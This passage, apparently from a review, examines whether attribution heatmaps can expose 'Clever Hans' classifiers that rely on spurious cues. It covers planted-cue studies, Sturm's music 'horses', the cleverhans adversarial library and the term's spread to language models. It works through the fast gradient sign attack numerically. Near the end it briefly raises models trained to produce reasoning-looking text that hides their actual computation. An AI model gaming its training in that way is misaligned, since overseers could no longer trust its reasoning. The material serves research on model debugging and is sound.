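Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, added slight random noise to 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, moving each pixel value up or down by 8. The predicted labels stayed the same, but for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a method related to LRP), less than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average. The overall shape of the heatmaps did not change substantially, so the noise would affect a person looking for a bright corner less than someone reading individual pixels. SpRAy should also be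 less sensitive to such noise, because it adds up relevance in a coarse grid before it compares heatmaps.

Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the methods were broken. A network with many parameters divides the space of possible images into many small regions, each with its own gradient, and a slight change can move an image into another region. The heatmaps for the original and altered images may therefore both be correct. The researchers also showed that people can deliberately alter explanations without changing the predictions, so a harmless-looking explanation does not prove that a classifier is sound.

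### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Planting a cue in the training data tests more directly whether attribution can expose a Clever Hans classifier. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty sky from empty forest with 97 percent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

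The test compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods on 190 images with two reference maps, using structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical. The first reference map spreads all the relevance over the background and puts none on the animal. The second adjusts the first to match the same method's heatmap of the background without the animal. The table shows six of the 15 methods. VarGrad, one of the methods, measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

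| Method | Similarity to the plain background map | Similarity to the adjusted map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a spurious background, and described the evidence from the two reference maps as similar. But the results from the two maps disagree completely for VarGrad, and a related method also scored close to zero on the plain map. The adjusted map is a weak standard because it contains the method's own output. An edge detector would probably score well on the adjusted map too, since it marks the same edges in the bamboo with or without a dog.

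The methods were of little use for detecting a different fault, mislabelled training images. When a tenth of the training images had the wrong label, the heatmap of a mislabelled image closely resembled the one from a network trained with the correct label, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. With heatmaps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the second classifier did not highlight the part they had expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected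 a classifier trained on mislabelled data more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because its predictions were wrong.

A Clever Hans classifier makes few wrong predictions while the cue is present, so the evidence people in this study found most convincing would usually be missing.

### Known and unknown cues

The 2020 experiment shows how heatmaps look when experimenters know the cue and choose images that contain it. In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues distinguished this situation from the one developers usually face. Besides the study of 200 people, they measured explanations directly on three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognizing ten breeds of dog.

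In each task they gave one class a cue, such as a hospital tag for children in the stage before puberty, and trained a classifier on the altered images. To verify that it relied on the cue, they added the cue to images from which it was missing and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model flawed if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class. They then made three main comparisons:

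- **Known cue.** They gave the flawed model an image with the cue and compared its heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the cue. A high similarity means the method can confirm a suspicion.
- **Unknown cue.** They gave the flawed and the sound model images without the cue and compared the two heatmaps. A high similarity means that nothing would alert a person who sees only such images.
- **False alarm.** They gave the sound model images with the cue and checked whether its heatmaps marked the cue anyway.

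The table combines the known-cue and false-alarm results for the tag. Each number is the SSIM between a method's heatmap and the ideal map of the tag. Adebayo and colleagues regard values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hand, flawed model | Hand, sound model | Knee, flawed model | Knee, sound model | Dogs, flawed model | Dogs, sound model |
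|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps mark the tag whether or not the model relies on it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the sound model than in the flawed one. A developer who saw only one of these heatmaps could not reliably tell whether the model was flawed.

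Guided Backprop has the highest scores for both flawed and sound models. Averaged over the three tasks, it also has the largest gap between the two, 0.13, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients, 0.06 for SmoothGrad and 0.04 for the plain gradient. So it separated flawed from sound models best here, although it did worst on the randomization test. The gap is useful only to someone who has both models. For someone with only one, Guided Backprop is the most misleading of the four methods because it gives sound models high scores too.

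When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the attribution maps' similarity to the ideal map fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across all tasks and methods. A person also cannot easily see this cue in the photograph. Another table in the same paper gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

When the unknown cue was a tag, the similarity between heatmaps from flawed and sound models was 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backprop and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods would reliably reveal the problem. By their own scale, though, 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity, so the heatmaps from those three methods did differ. But noisy heatmaps differ between any two networks, and comparing two separately trained sound models would show how much of the difference came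 from the cue.

The other two types of explanation also depended on knowing what to look for. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the flawed and sound models gave indistinguishable results. A method that finds concepts by dividing images into segments might not require the user to name the cue, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

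The third type ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, tagged training images ranked highest, so someone who examined a tagged test image might notice the pattern. But a common quality score for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the right class, also went up, so someone who trusted that score would have preferred the flawed model.

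The user study's result is less negative than "ineffective" suggests. Unwarned participants gave the flawed dog classifier lower ratings, a difference that Adebayo and colleagues marked as statistically significant. They still counted this as a failure because a rating in the middle of the scale is not a rejection. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and specialists might have rated the classifier even lower.

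### What this means for the huskies and the horses

The husky experiment met the conditions that Adebayo and colleagues give for confirming a cue with a heatmap. The cue was visible, the photographs contained it, and LIME explained the label that went with it. But many of the students had suspected the snow before they saw any explanation, so the experiment cannot establish that people would find a cue they had no other way to notice. Their earlier suspicion may also explain why they succeeded without being warned about the snow, unlike the unwarned participants in 2022.

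The horse tag is better evidence that attribution methods can discover unknown cues, because nobody had planted it. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues were looking at images that contained the cue. The unknown-cue measurement of 2022 is stricter than ordinary practice because it assumes that a person sees only images without the cue. A heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is absent, but about a fifth of the horse photographs had one, so heatmaps of the whole class would include tagged photographs even if the person choosing them suspected nothing. SpRAy's discovery of the padding around aeroplanes is also a counterexample to the view that attribution works only for known cues.

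The false alarms in 2022 show why the edits to the horse photographs mattered. A sound horse detector could also have produced a heatmap that highlighted the tag, so only removing and pasting the tag showed that this detector was unsound.

Other tests with planted cues gave similar results. Zhou, Booth, Ribeiro and Shah (2021) tested several attribution methods on visible and invisible cues and, according to Adebayo and colleagues, found them ineffective for the invisible ones. Bastings and colleagues found that for text the best method depends on the task and the cue, which is a reason not to choose a method for a new problem by its average ranking. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* reports a more favourable result, with a program rather than a person reading the heatmaps.

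### Three classifiers with the same explanation

Even an exactly calculated attribution can leave the important question unanswered. Suppose three horse detectors use the same two features, the horse's outline *h* and the tag *t*, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The detectors combine the features differently, but all score 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is. The table shows the integrated gradients for a tagged horse, with a baseline of zeros.

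| Rule | Formula | Relevance of the outline | Relevance of the tag | Score after removing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | *h* + *t* − *ht* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each feature adds half | (*h* + *t*) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both features are necessary | *ht* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The explanations for the first and third detectors are identical, but without the tag the first still recognizes the horse with full confidence and the third does not recognize it at all.

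Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that using attribution scores to infer how a model behaves, including whether it relies on a spurious feature, can be no better than random guessing. The result holds for model families as flexible as neural networks and for attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations.

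The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that the family contains misleading models, not that ordinary training often produces them. Someone who knows more about the model, for example that it adds up its features, can infer more. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once a developer has a specific question about a model, running it repeatedly on altered inputs can give a better answer than a complicated attribution method. In the example, deleting the tag and running the detector once more is enough to distinguish the three rules.

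## How the Clever Hans name and the husky story spread

Deleting a tag and rerunning the detector is the same kind of test that Pfungst ran when he put blinders on Hans. Bob Sturm, who studies programs that analyse music, had tested classifiers this way and named them after the horse before Lapuschkin and colleagues reported the copyright tag in December 2015.

### Music programs that Sturm called "horses"

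According to *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023), Sturm argued in 2013 that accuracy alone cannot show whether a program recognizes musical genres or relies on irrelevant factors, and he used Clever Hans as an illustration. In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014), he made "horse" a technical term for a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat, such as recognizing genre, but actually uses irrelevant characteristics. He tested three leading programs with two experiments modelled on those that had exposed Hans.

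Sturm described one such system for a general audience in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*. It sorted recordings into seven rhythms with 88 percent accuracy. The rhythm labels in that collection correlated closely with tempo, so a program that measured only tempo could do well. For example, if every rumba had 96 to 104 beats per minute and every cha-cha had 112 to 128, such a program would label a 104-beat rumba a cha-cha once it was sped up by 10 percent, although a listener would still hear a rumba. When Sturm slightly changed the tempo of the test recordings, the real system did no better than chance.

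He tested another system, which recognized ten genres with 82 percent accuracy, on random pieces composed by a computer. He kept pieces that the system confidently assigned to each genre and played them to people, who could not recognize any of the genres. The test shows that the system assigned genres to music in which the listeners could not hear them, but unlike the tempo test, it does not identify the cue the system used.

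In the forum post *On horses in MIR* (2014), Sturm wrote that the word "horse" was not an insult and that a "horse" might be good enough for some uses. A program that sorts dances by tempo could serve a runner who wants music at a certain speed, but not a dance teacher. He had just used the term in a conference talk and joked that listeners might want to hit him for it. Thibault Langlois replied that a provocative label could help get attention, and blamed the datasets. He suggested training on a very large collection and using a separate one as an external test set.

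By 2016 Sturm was applying the idea to deep learning. In *The "Horse" Inside* (2016), he examined a system built with the method that had won a 2013 competition in recognizing Latin music genres, with 77.6 percent accuracy. He retrained it on a public collection of ballroom dances and tried to find out what it had learned. He pointed out that nobody can ask such a system how it works, because its input has to be ten seconds of sound, or 220,500 numbers. A blog post about the paper mentions that he had explained "horses" at a machine learning meetup in Paris that February, so the idea was already reaching people outside music research.

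### A software library for adversarial examples

In October 2016, *cleverhans v0.1* (Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) introduced a software library for testing classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to mislead a classifier, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Developers can use the library to measure how well a classifier withstands such changes, or to train the classifier on altered inputs to make it more resistant.

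One of the methods in the library, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a horse if the total is above zero. A photo has a total of 1. Moving every pixel by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers the total, reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. The total becomes −1 and the classifier no longer reports a horse, although each pixel has changed by only about 5 of its 255 brightness steps.

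This does not require a tag or other spurious cue. The attacker adds the change after training, whereas a spurious cue is already in the collected data. The two problems can overlap, since pasting a copyright tag on a photo of a car would be an effective attack on the Fisher vector horse detector. The methods are also related, because the attack follows the gradient of the error with respect to each pixel, and a gradient heatmap displays a very similar quantity.

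The library's subject differs from Sturm's, but its name comes from him. Goodfellow and colleagues did not explain the name in their 2016 report, but the CleverHans documentation later traced it to a talk by Sturm and to his 2014 paper. The documentation describes the horse as a metaphor for systems that score very highly on test data resembling their training data but do not understand the task and do poorly on other inputs, which is close to Sturm's meaning. Still, anyone who met the name through the library or its blog would have associated it with attacks, because Goodfellow and Papernot (2016) introduced the "Clever Hans blog" in *Breaking things is easy* as a place to discuss the ways an attacker can break machine learning.

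### The 2019 paper and its press release

In the December 2015 preprint about the horse tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote of "artefactual features" and biases in the training data, but did not use the name "Clever Hans." The group first used the name in a title in 2019.

In their 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues borrowed the term from psychology for decisions based on spurious correlations in the training data. Their discussion uses it a little more loosely, grouping "Clever Hans" strategies with other undesired behaviour. Its three examples are the tag, the padding around aeroplanes, and the nudging of the pinball table, which involved no spurious cue.

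Their institutes announced the paper in a press release, which the Bernstein Network published as *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). The release made stronger claims than the paper. In it, Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the researchers, called systems of this kind "completely useless in practice" and said it was quite conceivable that half of the AI systems in use relied on Clever Hans strategies.

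Nothing in the paper supports the figure of one half. The group had examined two image classifiers and some networks that played Atari games, which were not a sample of systems in use. "Useless" is also too strong for the Fisher vector classifier, because it reached an average precision of 82.71 percent for trains, and most photographs of trains show rails.

In the release, nudging the table in Pinball is also one of the "smart" strategies, although the paper gives it as an example of what people would consider cheating. Wojciech Samek said in the release that the systems playing Pinball and Breakout had "understood" the games.

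### Heinzerling's essay on language processing

Benjamin Heinzerling, a language processing researcher, published the essay *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* in the online magazine The Gradient on 26 August 2019. He used "the Clever Hans effect" to mean that a learner solves a task by learning the wrong thing. His main example was Niven and Kao's study of BERT, a widely used language model. BERT had to read a claim and a reason, then choose which of two statements connects them. It chose correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the best earlier model and 50 percent for guessing.

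Niven and Kao distrusted the result and investigated it in three steps:

1. They counted words in the answer options and found that a single word, such as "not", "is" or "do", predicted the right option better than chance.
2. They gave BERT only the two options, without the claim or the reason. Nobody can work out the answer from the options alone, yet BERT still got 71 percent right.
3. They built a version of the dataset in which these words no longer predicted the answer. BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

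None of these steps involves an attribution method. The partial-input experiment is strong evidence because it rules out the intended reasoning. The altered dataset plays the same role as cutting out the copyright tag. Heinzerling also cited McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, who had found that models judging whether one sentence follows from another rely on superficial rules, and whose test set is named HANS.

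He recommended that dataset makers delete part of each input, shuffle the words, assign random labels or replace the content words, and then check how far accuracy falls. If it barely falls, the dataset probably contains cues that let a model succeed without the intended skill. He also wanted researchers to report how often a model gives the same answer after an edit that doesn't change the meaning. His remedies did not include heatmaps either.

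A few months later, Kavumba, Inoue, Heinzerling and colleagues (2019) used the name in a more hopeful title, *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*. They reported that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did not appear to rely on superficial cues in the task they studied.

### Huskies, horses and tanks in retelling

The horse tag has become a standard example, and some of its details have changed in the retelling. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a watermark on every horse photograph in the training set. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the classifier as almost perfectly accurate.

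| Detail | Original study | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Horse photographs with a tag | About a fifth | All of them, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* |
| Performance on horses | Average precision of 80.45% | Almost perfect, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* |
| Usefulness | Found many untagged horses by other cues | "Completely useless in practice", in the 2019 press release |

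These changes make the story simpler and more dramatic, but they leave out why the tag was hard to find. Only a minority of the photographs had one, and an almost perfect score might have raised suspicion, as the 99 percent score on sugar beet leaves did.

The husky experiment can be misunderstood in a different way. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created the flaw by choosing 20 photographs, and they trained only a simple classifier on features from an existing network. A version in which a deep network accidentally learns to rely on snow from a large collection would present the flaw as a discovery. It would also suggest that the experiment shows how often such flaws arise, which it can't do because the flaw was planted. The story works well as an illustration, which is how the task instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* used it.

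Both stories resemble an older one about a program meant to recognize tanks. Heinzerling dates versions of it to the 1960s. In his version, the military trained a neural network on photographs in which one type of tank appeared only in bright pictures and another only in darker ones, so the network learned to tell them apart by brightness. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) mentions snow and trees as possible cues and describes the historical details as shaky. The tank story is therefore poor evidence that such failures happen. The horse tag is much better evidence, because other researchers can look at the photographs and train their own classifiers on them, as Schramowski and colleagues did.

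### Whether these episodes made attribution methods popular

Interest in attribution predates the 2019 paper. Zeiler and Fergus published occlusion in 2013, and LRP, LIME, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients all appeared between 2015 and 2017. Lapuschkin and colleagues themselves described recent work that already explained predictions in many real applications. They also wrote that explaining decisions had not yet been a major focus of the debate about machine intelligence. Researchers have a reason to stress the novelty of their topic, but this remark fits poorly with the idea that the husky and horse-tag studies had already made such explanations routine.

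The spread of the husky experiment is harder to measure because it appeared in the same 2016 paper as LIME. Later work may cite that paper because of the huskies, because it applied LIME to hospital records, or because it needed a reference for explainable AI, and a citation count doesn't distinguish these reasons. Separating them would require reading a sample of the citing papers and recording why each one cites it.

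Other developments in these years would have encouraged interest in attribution even if no Clever Hans classifier had been found. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018, and lawyers disagreed about whether it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Lapuschkin and colleagues mentioned the regulation as a context in which their kind of analysis could help.

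In 2017 Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which built on the same idea as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2008 proposal. SHAP adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. In the earlier example, either snow patch alone raises the probability of "wolf" from 0.1 to 0.9, so a patch contributes 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Each patch gets 0.4, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.8. An analyst with a table of customer data could want scores that add up in this way without having heard of the husky story or Clever Hans.

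Work that used the name Clever Hans before 2020 gives little support for the narrower claim that attribution became the usual way to find such classifiers. Sturm found them by changing the tempo of recordings, and Niven and Kao by counting words and withholding part of the input. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered hidden failures. Its examples of Clever Hans predictors in medicine include the pneumonia and hip fracture networks, but the main evidence against those networks came from comparing test sets. According to *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), systematic checks of datasets for Clever Hans effects of any kind remain limited in clinical speech research.

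### The name in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers use other words for the same problem. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by proponents of the term "shortcut learning", presented it as a common name for failures that others had described as dataset bias, the tank legend or the Clever Hans effect. "Shortcut" seems to have been more successful than "Clever Hans" as a technical label. Of the seven earlier surveys listed in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, five use "shortcut" as their main term, one uses "spurious correlation", one uses "confounder" and none uses "Clever Hans". *Navigating Shortcuts* itself treats Clever Hans behaviour as equivalent to its own definition of a shortcut.

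The group behind the 2019 paper has done much to keep the name in use. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) cites four papers from 2022 to 2025 with "Clever Hans" in their titles, and each has Lapuschkin or Montavon, both members of that group, as an author. The name has also spread to other groups and other kinds of data.

In audio research, the name Clever Hans keeps its narrow meaning. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an experiment with recordings of emotional speech, in which researchers added a cough to every recording labelled "happy" to test whether an explanation method would point to it. The AUC for recognizing "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The cough was placed at a random moment, so the method had to find it separately in each recording. *All I Hear is Noise*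 applies the name to medical recordings, where the recording conditions alone may reveal a diagnosis such as dementia.

*Model Science* (2025) extends the name Clever Hans to models trained without labels, following Kauffmann and colleagues. Because these models have no label to predict, a cue is spurious only in relation to what people later use the model for. Relying on the text logos that made images similar for CLIP is a fault in a truck classifier, but it would help someone search for pictures of a brand.

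In work on large language models, the name "Clever Hans" covers several different problems. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* uses it to introduce spurious correlations in text. Its example is a model that learns from repeated stereotypes that being male is a characteristic of doctors, much like the image classifier of Selvaraju and colleagues that used gender to tell doctors from nurses. In both cases, the cue is a feature of the training data.

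*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* applies the name Clever Hans to training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. If the training rewards text that looks like careful reasoning, the model may get better at producing such text without making its computation any more visible. The paper argues this by analogy, not from an experiment. This is closer to what happened with Hans than the copyright tag case is, because Hans also learned from the reactions of the people who judged him, whereas the tag was in the photographs regardless of anyone's reactions.

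*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses the name most broadly, applying it to a method for explaining models rather than to a classifier. An autoencoder converts its input into another form and then tries to rebuild the input from it. Here the other form is ordinary language, which people can read as an explanation. The paper compares a successful reconstruction to Hans's correct answers, because it confirms the result without revealing how the system reached it. This comparison does not require a spurious cue, and keeps only the original point that a good score does not show how a system achieved it.
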